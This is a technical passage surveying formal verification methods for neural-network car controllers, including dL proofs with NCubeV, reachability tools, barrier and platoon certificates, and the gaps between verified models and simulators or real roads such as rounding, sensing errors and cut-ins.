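The last row is for the retrained network, and its 100 per cent excludes the small area at gaps up to 0.08 m that needs an emergency brake. NNV's proof covers 0.1 s, the longest time between two decisions in this model, so it covers about one decision. If every part of the state space took NNV equally long, covering all of it for 0.1 s would take about three months on the same computer.

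NCubeV's developers ran this comparison on their own benchmark and chose the settings for the other tools. Experts in those tools might have obtained better results, and the comparison doesn't cover later versions. The 124 seconds also exclude the work of finding and proving the envelope, which the closed-loop tools don't need. However, better settings alone wouldn't extend those tools' proofs from a fixed time to trips of any length.

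In principle, a closed-loop tool can contribute to an unlimited guarantee by showing that no trajectory leaves the invariant. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV. Because NNV accepts only linear constraints, they had to approximate the invariant's curved edge. If the approximation is slightly too large, it includes states from which even full braking fails, and the tool is bound to find unsafe trajectories. They therefore made the approximation slightly too small, in one configuration leaving out all closing speeds within 5 m/s of the limit. NNV then "verified" the retrained network for gaps between 2 and 3 m, but it also "verified" the original network, which has known violations.

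An approximation like this can leave most of a network's violations unchecked. At a gap of 2.5 m, the invariant permits closing speeds up to about 22.4 m/s, and the two-unit network brakes too gently from about 14.8 m/s upwards. Leaving out the top 5 m/s excludes two thirds of these failures from the check. Leaving out less would help only up to a point, because a car that brakes fully at the edge of the invariant stays exactly on that edge. Any excess in the computed set therefore extends beyond the invariant.

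### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate gives an unlimited guarantee without following the car step by step. It is a function F of the system's state that meets these conditions:

- F is zero or negative in every starting state.
- F is positive in every unsafe state.
- Wherever F is zero, it decreases as the system moves.

The system can get from a starting state to an unsafe one only if F increases through zero, which the last condition rules out. This argument holds for any length of time.

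For a closing car, the cruise control invariant gives the candidate function v² − 2Bp, where v is the relative speed, p the gap and B the strongest braking. It narrowly fails the last condition because it stays constant under full braking. If B is 100 m/s², using 90 instead of B in the function fixes this, provided that the network brakes harder than 90 m/s² whenever a closing car is on the new boundary. But the certificate then covers fewer starting states. At a closing speed of 25 m/s, the gap must be at least 3.47 m instead of 3.125 m.

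In Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, a program searches for such a function automatically. Their network steers a car at constant speed along a path, and its inputs are the distance from the path and the angle to it. The search works as follows:

1. Simulate trips from random starting states.
2. Use linear programming to find a quadratic function that is positive and decreases along the simulated trips.
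3. Use dReal, an SMT solver that accepts functions such as the sine, to look for a state outside the starting set where the function doesn't decrease fast enough. If there is one, simulate a trip from it and return to step 2.
4. Choose a level of the function that forms an ellipse around all the starting states and excludes all the unsafe ones, and confirm both properties with dReal.

The simulations only suggest a candidate, and the solver provides the proof. If the program reaches its limit on attempts, it stops without a conclusion, and the network may still be safe.

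Tuncali and colleagues proved that a car starting within 1 unit of distance and about 11 degrees of the path never gets more than 5 units away or turns nearly sideways. They tested networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons in a single hidden layer. The average time was 153 seconds for 1,000 neurons but 746 seconds for 300, so the number of neurons did not reliably predict the time.

These results seem to conflict with the 30-unit limit that Teuber and colleagues give for earlier work on unlimited-time verification "in similar settings", but the path-following problem may not count as similar, since it has only two state variables and a network with one hidden layer. dReal reached no verdict on the deeper car-following network. The proof also covers only a straight path, although training used a path with bends. It assumes that the network reacts at every instant, whereas the dL model allows for a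 delay between decisions.

A barrier certificate applies to one network, so retraining requires at least a new check of the certificate's conditions, while the dL proof stays the same. Checking a certificate also involves nonlinear conditions on a network, and Teuber and colleagues suggest using NCubeV for this instead of a general SMT solver, but they haven't tried it.

### Certificates for a platoon

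*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to many vehicles at once, in platoons that mix automated and human-driven cars. The goal was to prove string stability, which means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes along the line. Without it, a slight change of speed at the front can become a stop-and-go wave further back.

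The certificate assigns each vehicle a Lyapunov function, a number that is zero when the vehicle has the desired spacing and speed and rises as it departs from them. At each step, a vehicle's next value must not exceed a weighted sum of its own current value and its neighbours' current values, plus an allowance for outside disturbances. The weights must add up to less than one. Suppose they are 0.6 for the vehicle itself and 0.3 for the car ahead. If all values start at 1 or less and there are no outside disturbances, they are at most 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two.

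Neural networks represent the controller, the Lyapunov functions and the vehicles' motion, so ordinary network verifiers can check the conditions. Since a learned model of motion is never perfect, Zhou and colleagues measure its error on a grid of states and add an allowance for the states in between. The certificate must hold by a margin at least as large as this total. Calculating the allowance requires assuming a known limit on how abruptly the real vehicles' behaviour can change from one state to the next.

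If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method adds it to the training data and continues training. For 50 vehicles, training and checking each one separately exceeded the four-hour limit. Vehicles with the same dynamics and equivalent positions in the platoon can share a certificate, which cut the total to about 18 minutes, including 47 seconds of checking. In simulation, the original controller amplified a large, slow speed disturbance by a factor of 4.6, while the certified controller reduced it to 0.99 of its original size.

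A string stability certificate does not rule out collisions, because it contains no minimum gap. If the cars drive close enough together, even a disturbance that dies out along the platoon could cause a crash.

### Steering from LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser rays. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer a small racing car through corridors with right-angled turns, using only these distances. The corridor's shape is known, so they could calculate each ray's length from the car's position and heading, and include the sensor in the closed-loop model.

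Researchers used a tool called Verisig to check that the car stays at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to round one corner. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. To limit the approximation error, they had to divide this strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide, and sometimes 0.2 cm. For networks reading 21 rays, checking one piece took between 1 and 6.5 hours on average, and Verisig could not verify some networks even with 0.1 cm pieces.

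Rays that run almost parallel to a wall are one reason for this. If the wall is 40 cm away, a ray at 85 degrees from the perpendicular travels 4.59 m before hitting it, and a ray at 84 degrees travels 3.83 m. One degree of uncertainty in the heading therefore makes the measurement uncertain by 76 cm. A ray near a corner may also hit either of two walls, and the tool has to consider both, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

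Ivanov and colleagues put the limit for verification at around 40 sensor rays (the car's full sensor has 1,081) and two layers of 128 units, but no single network reached both. With 41 rays, verification worked only for networks with two layers of 64 units. Even then, they stopped two of the 100 pieces after 24 hours, and the average of 3.3 hours per piece implies about two weeks of computing.

### Steering from camera images

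No one can write a short formula that turns a car's position into the pixels its camera records. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, therefore check recorded images instead of the car's motion. Their networks steer a simulated car at a constant 20 mph (about 9 m/s) on a highway and on an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

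At regular points along the road, the simulator renders the same view twice, for example once in clear air and once in fog. Ghalan and colleagues then blend the two images:

image(s) = clear + s · (fog − clear), for any strength s from 0 to 1

The verifier deals with one unknown, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels, which is why it can handle a network with 101,888 ReLU units, while NCubeV has handled only a few hundred. It replaces each unit with straight-line upper and lower bounds, much like the triangle described above, and computes how far the blend can move the steering from its value on the clear image. To keep the bounds tight, it splits the range of s into 16 pieces.

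The limit on this deviation is 0.84 degrees and comes from the width of the lane. The car has 67 cm to spare on each side, and at this speed a steering error that large takes it to the edge of the lane in 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds based on which steering errors made cars begin to leave the lane on the highway. They certify a network if its average deviation over the lap stays below the limit, even when s takes the worst value at each point.

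They also drove every network under every condition. The four cases in clear conditions pass automatically, because the method measures deviations from the clear image. The other twelve turned out as follows:

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in its lane | 5 | 2 |
| Left its lane | 0 | 5 |

The agreement is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't prove that a car will stay in its lane. A network that steers 2 degrees too far left for half the lap and 2 degrees too far right for the other half has an average deviation of zero, yet the car leaves the lane after 1.2 seconds. The bound also doesn't cover the images a car's camera captures when the car drifts, because they aren't in the recorded data.

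The study's own results show this weakness. On the arterial road, the network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun, yet its average deviation at the full strength used in those laps was only 69 per cent of the limit in fog and 37 per cent in low sun. The average probably misses some dangerous steering errors. The network failed certification because its deviation exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases. However, deviation at intermediate strengths can't explain why the cars left the lane at full strength.

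In the two cases where the method rejected a network that drove well, no single strength of fog or darkness exceeds the limit. The network fails the check only if the strength changes from point to point in the most harmful way. Ten strengths at each of 133 points give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive, but evaluating the network on 1,330 images would find the worst one, because the worst average is the average of each point's own worst deviation. Ghalan and colleagues present the coverage of these combinations as a major advantage. Compared with evaluating the 1,330 images, the bound adds a guarantee for all the strengths between those ten.

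### Predicting reachable sets with another network

Closed-loop tools are usually too slow to run while a car is driving. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate one of these tools, NNV, using a million training examples computed with NNV. The network takes ranges for the acceleration, the steering angle and six quantities that describe the vehicle's motion, such as position, heading and speed. It outputs the range of states the vehicle can reach one step later.

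The trained network takes about 0.1 seconds per step, compared with 10 seconds for NNV. To check a planned manoeuvre, the car's software applies the network repeatedly to look about one second ahead. If the car might leave the road or touch another vehicle, it brakes. The network and NNV gave the same verdict in all 100 trials with one car and all 100 with two cars.

This is a fast prediction, not a proof. With a single car, the predicted range covered 98.6 per cent of the positions NNV computed after one step and 95.1 per cent after five. The missing positions may include a collision. Some may be harmless, since NNV's sets can contain positions the car can't reach, but the prediction doesn't show which. Agreement in 200 trials is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5 per cent in similar situations. The method checks whether a proposed acceleration and steering angle are safe,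 but doesn't examine the network that proposed them.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on how long the guarantee has to last. A guarantee for trips of any length, as in car following, requires a dL proof or a barrier certificate. If the control literature contains a suitable invariant, a dL proof is preferable because it remains valid after retraining, allows for delays between decisions and can lead to a full list of violations. If no invariant is known and the system has few variables, an automatic search for a barrier certificate is worth trying.

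For a short manoeuvre, closed-loop reachability needs only the equations of motion and a set of starting states, so an engineer doesn't have to devise an invariant first. It works best when that set is small, so it suits a parking manoeuvre that always begins in nearly the same place better than a merge that can begin at any speed.

An ordinary open-loop verifier is enough for some requirements. For example, a cruise control may have to keep a gap of 1.5 seconds of driving plus 5 m, which is 50 m at 30 m/s. This rule is linear in the speed, so the verifier can check the network's response to it without approximating a curve. Demarchi and colleagues trained networks with 30 to 90 hidden units to imitate a production cruise control with a gap rule of this kind, and used their tool NEVER2 to check design requirements. But such a rule doesn't by itself ensure that the car can stop in time.

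None of these methods proves that a car steered by a camera network stays in its lane. If the car also measures gaps and speeds by other means, a guard based on a controller monitor is more practical for preventing collisions with the car ahead, because the size of the network doesn't matter. Such a guard is also faster than the prediction network of Fan and colleagues and is backed by a proof, although the proof holds only for situations that the dL model covers. Their method can handle steering and several surrounding cars, for which a proved monitor may not exist.

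The table shows what the studies achieved, and each method may be able to do more. The first row also includes the highway networks of Prebet and colleagues.

| Method and study | Time horizon | Vehicle model | Network size | Kind of specification | Lists all violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dL proof with NCubeV (Teuber and colleagues; Prebet and colleagues) | Unlimited | Cars on a straight lane | Up to 512 ReLU units | Polynomial, any logical structure | Yes |
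| Closed-loop reachability with NNV (Teuber and colleagues) | 0.1 s | Cars on a straight lane | 256 ReLU units | Linear | No |
| Closed-loop reachability with Verisig (Ivanov and colleagues) | 7 s | Steered car at constant throttle, with LiDAR | 2 layers of 64 units with 41 rays, or of 128 with 21 | Minimum distance from walls | No |
| Barrier certificate (Tuncali and colleagues) | Unlimited | Steered car at constant speed on a straight path | Up to 1,000 units in one layer | Limits on distance and angle | No |
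| Platoon certificate (Zhou and colleagues) | Unlimited | Learned model of up to 50 vehicles | 3 layers, 64 units wide | Disturbances don't grow | No |
| Bounds on camera steering (Ghalan and colleagues) | None; recorded images | Used only to set the steering limit | Up to 101,888 ReLU units | Average steering deviation | No |
| Predicted reachable sets (Fan and colleagues) | About 1 s, without proof | Steered cars with six state variables | Doesn't check a controller network | Staying on the road, no overlap | No |
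| Open-loop check with NEVER2 (Demarchi and colleagues) | Single decisions | None | Up to 90 ReLU units | Linear | No |

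## What a proof about the model leaves open on the road

A successful check with NCubeV establishes an implication: if the car and its surroundings behave like the dL model, the cars never collide. No verifier can establish the "if" part, because it concerns a physical car. For a network driving behind another car, it includes these assumptions:

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
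| The car ahead never brakes harder than Bmax | It slows down faster than that, for example because it hits something |
| The ego car can always brake at Bmin | Full braking produces less deceleration, for example on ice |
| A chosen acceleration takes effect at once | The car responds some time after the command |
| At most T seconds pass between decisions | The time stamps of two decisions are further apart |
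| The software carries out the action the network chose | The car speeds up after a "brake" command |
| Measured positions and speeds are exact | Two sensors disagree, or the gap changes at a rate that doesn't fit the measured speeds |
| Both cars stay in one straight lane | The measured gap jumps |
| The network computes with real numbers | The car's chip and an exact calculation give different outputs |
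| The verification software is correct | A second tool finds a violation |

The car's software can detect most of these failures during driving, if engineers have programmed it to check for them. The last two may produce no detectable sign until they contribute to a crash.

Ordinary roads and brakes can violate the second and third assumptions. A 5 per cent downhill slope reduces a car's braking by about 0.5 m/s², so a car that can stop from 30 m/s in 90 m on a level road needs about 100 m on the slope. An engineer therefore has to choose Bmin for the worst road the car will use, and accept longer gaps everywhere else. Brakes also need time to respond. At 30 m/s, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 9 m to the stopping distance. T doesn't cover this delay, because it limits only the wait for the next decision.

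### When "brake" speeds the car up

According to the written specification of the ABZ exercise, "brake" always slows the car unless it is already stopped. Prebet and colleagues examined the supplied agents by hand and found that the agents used a different set of actions.

In the simulator's configuration for these agents, the car has a target speed from 0 to 40 m/s, in steps of 5 m/s. "Brake" lowers the target by one step and "accelerate" raises it by one step. A simple controller then changes the car's speed in proportion to the difference between the target and the actual speed.

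The actual speed lags behind the target, so the two can be far apart. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20. "Brake" lowers the target to 15, and the car accelerates until it reaches 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues point out in their conference slides that the opposite can happen too. If the car is driving at 30 m/s with a target of 15, "accelerate" raises the target to 20 and the car slows down.

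This undermines the check at its most important point, because the monitor accepts "brake" in every state of the invariant. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 10 m. If it first speeds up to 15 m/s, it needs 22.5 m to stop, in addition to the distance it covers while speeding up. A network could output "brake" at the right moment, pass verification and still hit a stationary car.

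Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct control of the acceleration and trained new networks with the supplied scripts. Both highway networks in their results come from this training, so none of the verification results applies to the agents that came with the exercise.

The replacement setting is also easy to misuse. It takes two numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration, and the simulator spaces the actions evenly between them. If a programmer enters a list of the desired accelerations instead, the simulator uses the first two entries as the limits. The list −5, 0, 5 would produce the actions −5, −2.5 and 0, so "idle" would brake and "accelerate" would hold the speed.

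### Other ways the simulator departs from the model

Hard braking is rare in the simulator's default traffic, but this doesn't undermine the proof, because the model allows everything the simulated driver does and more. The "brake" mismatch is more serious because the simulated car does something the model excludes.

The simulator also occasionally produces speeds below zero or above the top speed V. When the ego car is behind another car, a small excess over V matters little, because V doesn't appear in the comparison of stopping positions. When the ego car is ahead, the proof depends on V. Suppose V is 40 m/s and a car approaches from behind at 42 m/s. Even if the ego car drives at its top speed, the gap shrinks by 2 m every second, so the other car eventually hits it, however large the gap was at first. The formula doesn't account for this because it squares the difference between V and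 the speed, so it treats 42 m/s like 38. On a real road, V would have to be a speed that no car behind exceeds, which a legal speed limit doesn't ensure.

### Should the model have changed instead?

Prebet and colleagues call such discrepancies the model-to-simulation gap, by analogy with the drop in performance when agents trained in simulation move to the real world. They treat the model as correct and the simulator as faulty throughout their study, but at the end they ask whether they should instead have left the network's actions alone and built a different model in KeYmaera X.

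They defend their choice by pointing to the specification, which describes direct braking, and add that other projects may have no such document. This is convincing as a reading of the exercise, but it doesn't settle which version is closer to a real car. If a real car's network passed a target speed to a lower-level controller, a model with direct braking would be wrong even if it matched the specification.

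A model with a target speed would also need a different envelope. With the target at 40 m/s and one decision per second, the network would have to choose "brake" eight times to bring the target to zero, and the car might accelerate during the first few seconds. "Brake" would then no longer be a safe fallback in every state now in the invariant. The proof would need larger gaps between cars, or an extra emergency brake that bypasses the target speed.

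The slides conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. The evidence supports this for the default settings. But making the simulator agree with the model would show only that the two match, and the study compares neither with a physical car.

### Bringing rounding errors into the guarantee

The proof does not account for the rounding that a car's chip does at every step. Small controllers often use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with a binary point in a fixed position. With eight bits after the point, dropping the remaining bits causes an error of up to 1/256. This happens thousands of times per decision, and the errors can add up.

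*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the dL guarantee to cover such errors. It first shows that a safe envelope can fail at the slightest inaccuracy, using the example of a robot that can only stand still or move towards a wall. The robot is safe if it always picks a speed at which it can't reach the wall before its next decision. But if its actual speed may be slightly higher than the chosen one, it can creep forward even when it chooses zero, and eventually touch the wall. Stopping earlier only delays this. If the robot can also back away, it can correct the error.

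To capture the difference, they describe control as a game in which a player called Demon chooses an action from the envelope and an opponent called Angel chooses the errors and the behaviour of the surroundings. The envelope is robust if Demon can always prevent a collision. Their practical test for this is a formula of real arithmetic. An envelope can fail the test and still be robust, because the invariant may contain states that the system never reaches. Where the invariant is also the initial condition, as in car following, a trip can start in any state in the invariant, so an envelope that fails the test is not robust.

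The envelope for the 2024 car-following network failed because, at the edge of the invariant, it allows a closing car only full braking at exactly B, and an error of any size can make the braking slightly weaker. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope and proved the new version safe and robust. The extra distance needed can be small. With B = 100 m/s² and errors of up to 1 m/s², an envelope that assumes braking of only 99 m/s² must allow about 3.16 m for a car to lose a closing speed of 25 m/s, compared with 3.125 m at the full 100 m/s².

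Once the envelope is robust, the query to NCubeV gains one variable, the error e:

Is there a state in the invariant, and an e between −δ and δ, for which g(p, v) + e violates the monitor?

NCubeV still treats the network g as exact, and e is the difference between the output of that ideal network and that of the version running on the chip. The program Daisy then chooses the number of bits for each variable so that the rounding error provably stays within δ. This indirect approach is useful because existing tools that verify fixed-point networks directly don't support polynomial conditions.

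For a network that chooses among three actions, a tiny error can change the decision if two outputs are almost equal. The check therefore has to show that wherever the decision can change, every action it can change to is allowed.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert applied the method to four networks from three case studies:

| Network | Check without errors | Check with errors | Time to generate the code | Bits needed at uniform precision |
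|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 |
| Car following, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 |

All four passed. The allowed error was 1 m/s² for the first network and 0.01 in each output for the second. The paper concludes that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead, which fits three rows. In the first row, the check took more than four times as long, probably because the revised condition is more complicated, though nine minutes is manageable.

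Varying the precision between variables saved only 2 to 6 per cent of the bits and hardly any running time. The code for the first network takes 567 clock cycles on a programmable chip. If the chip ran at 100 million cycles per second, that would be under 6 microseconds, a negligible part of the 0.1 seconds between decisions.

The allowance of 1 m/s² can also cover inaccurate brakes, but only if rounding doesn't use all of it. Daisy could use the whole allowance for rounding, so the guarantee for the generated code leaves none for the brakes. An engineer would have to divide the allowance between rounding and brake error, or prove the network safe for a larger one. The case studies also don't include the highway networks, which had thousands of violations even in exact arithmetic.

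### Errors in what the car measures

The same framework can represent inaccurate sensors. The model changes the reading before the network receives it and restores the true value afterwards, because a measurement error doesn't change the car's actual state. The verifier must show that the network's action is safe in the true state for every reading within the permitted error.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert demonstrate safety under sensing errors only for the robot, with a simple formula in place of a network. That formula is safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured position and the chosen speed. The car-following studies include errors only in the output, so their proofs still assume exact sensing.

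A small measurement error can lead a guard to accept an unsafe action. In the earlier example, with the ego car at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s, coasting for a second requires a position difference of more than 85 m. If the sensor reports 21 m/s for the car ahead, that car's calculated stopping distance rises from 40 m to 44.1 m, and the requirement falls to 80.9 m. At a difference of 83 m, the guard would accept coasting. If the car ahead then brakes fully, the ego car has 118 m to stop in but needs 120 m. The guard can avoid this by using the lowest speed for the car ahead and the shortest gap that are consistent with the readings.

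This remedy works only if the errors have a known limit. No such limit covers a car that the sensors miss completely, as in the one crash that occurred despite the Asmeta enforcer. If a perception network estimates the gap from camera images, finding its largest possible error is itself a verification problem, much harder than checking the controller.

### A car that cuts in

Both highway proofs rely on the fact that cars in a single lane can't pass each other, which is why Prebet and colleagues could treat the cases "behind" and "ahead" separately. A lane change instantly breaks this assumption, even without any error in the network's output.

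Suppose the ego car is driving at 30 m/s and a car at 20 m/s moves into its lane, with a position difference of 40 m. With the usual values, braking requires more than 55 m, so the state is now outside the invariant. If the new car immediately brakes fully, the ego car hits it, even if the ego car also brakes immediately. If the new car keeps its speed, the ego car returns to the invariant after braking for 0.75 seconds and the guarantee applies again, but until then safety depends on the other driver.

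No controller can rule out a crash after every possible cut-in, so a realistic model would have to limit how closely other drivers may cut in. If the ego car is to change lanes itself, the envelope also has to specify when it may do so. The ego car would need enough distance from both the car ahead and the car behind in the new lane. The two existing conditions don't combine into such a rule, because one relies on braking and the other on accelerating.

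In the slides, the two-car model is the core problem even for roads with several lanes. This is reasonable, since a car in any lane must be able to stop behind the one in front. But the model doesn't include the decision to change lanes, and none of the proofs covers it.

### Software that has to be right

The proof also relies on several programs, and an error in any of them could let an unsafe network through:

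| Program | Task | Possible effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera X, with Mathematica for arithmetic | Proves the envelope safe | Accepts an envelope that allows a collision |
| PicoSAT | Proposes combinations of true and false inequalities | Leaves part of the input space unchecked |
| Z3 | Rules out impossible combinations and tests regions exactly | Discards a real violation |
| nnenum | Finds regions with possible violations | Misses a region because of rounding |
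| Daisy and the chip's compiler | Turn the network into fixed-point code | Produce code with an error larger than δ |

NCubeV also belongs on this list, since it computes the approximations and passes data between the other programs. KeYmaera X builds its proofs from small steps that a kernel checks, but it leaves much of the arithmetic to an external solver. In the proof that simplifies the highway query, arithmetic took 71 of the 105 seconds.

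An "unsafe" verdict is easy to check independently. An engineer can calculate the network's output at the reported state and evaluate the monitor, using exact fractions if necessary. No single state can confirm a "safe" verdict from NCubeV. Mosaic permits other linear verifiers, however, so the engineer can repeat the check with one of them in place of nnenum, and can also evaluate the monitor on millions of random states. Neither step is a proof, but each could expose a serious bug.

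Verifying with an error allowance may also help here. If nnenum's own rounding shifts the calculated acceleration by a millionth, a network that passed with an allowance of 1 m/s² is probably still safe with a very slightly smaller allowance. The allowance wouldn't help if a bug made the verifier skip a whole region.

### How large a network the method can handle

In these studies, the largest network with a safety proof has 270 ReLU units, and Teuber and colleagues verified it in 2024. The first highway network has 512 but was unsafe, and the networks that passed with rounding errors taken into account in 2025 were no larger than those of 2024.

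The software may be able to prove a 512-unit network safe, since listing the highway network's violations took only 3.6 hours, but a safe network of that size is still missing. Teuber and colleagues name the shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time as the main obstacle to further case studies, so training may currently limit the method as much as computing time does.

Networks that drive from camera images are much larger, commonly with millions of trained parameters, compared with about 12,700 in the larger car-following network. Even the research network that steered a simulated car from camera images had about 200 times as many ReLU units as the first highway network. Camera images also give a network far too many inputs for Mosaic to handle.

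Teuber, Lohar and Beckert argue that many control tasks need only networks of the size they verified. This is plausible for a component that receives a few positions and speeds and decides how hard to brake. A manufacturer could verify such a component separately and place it behind a large perception network. The proof would hold only while the perception network reports the gap and the speeds correctly.
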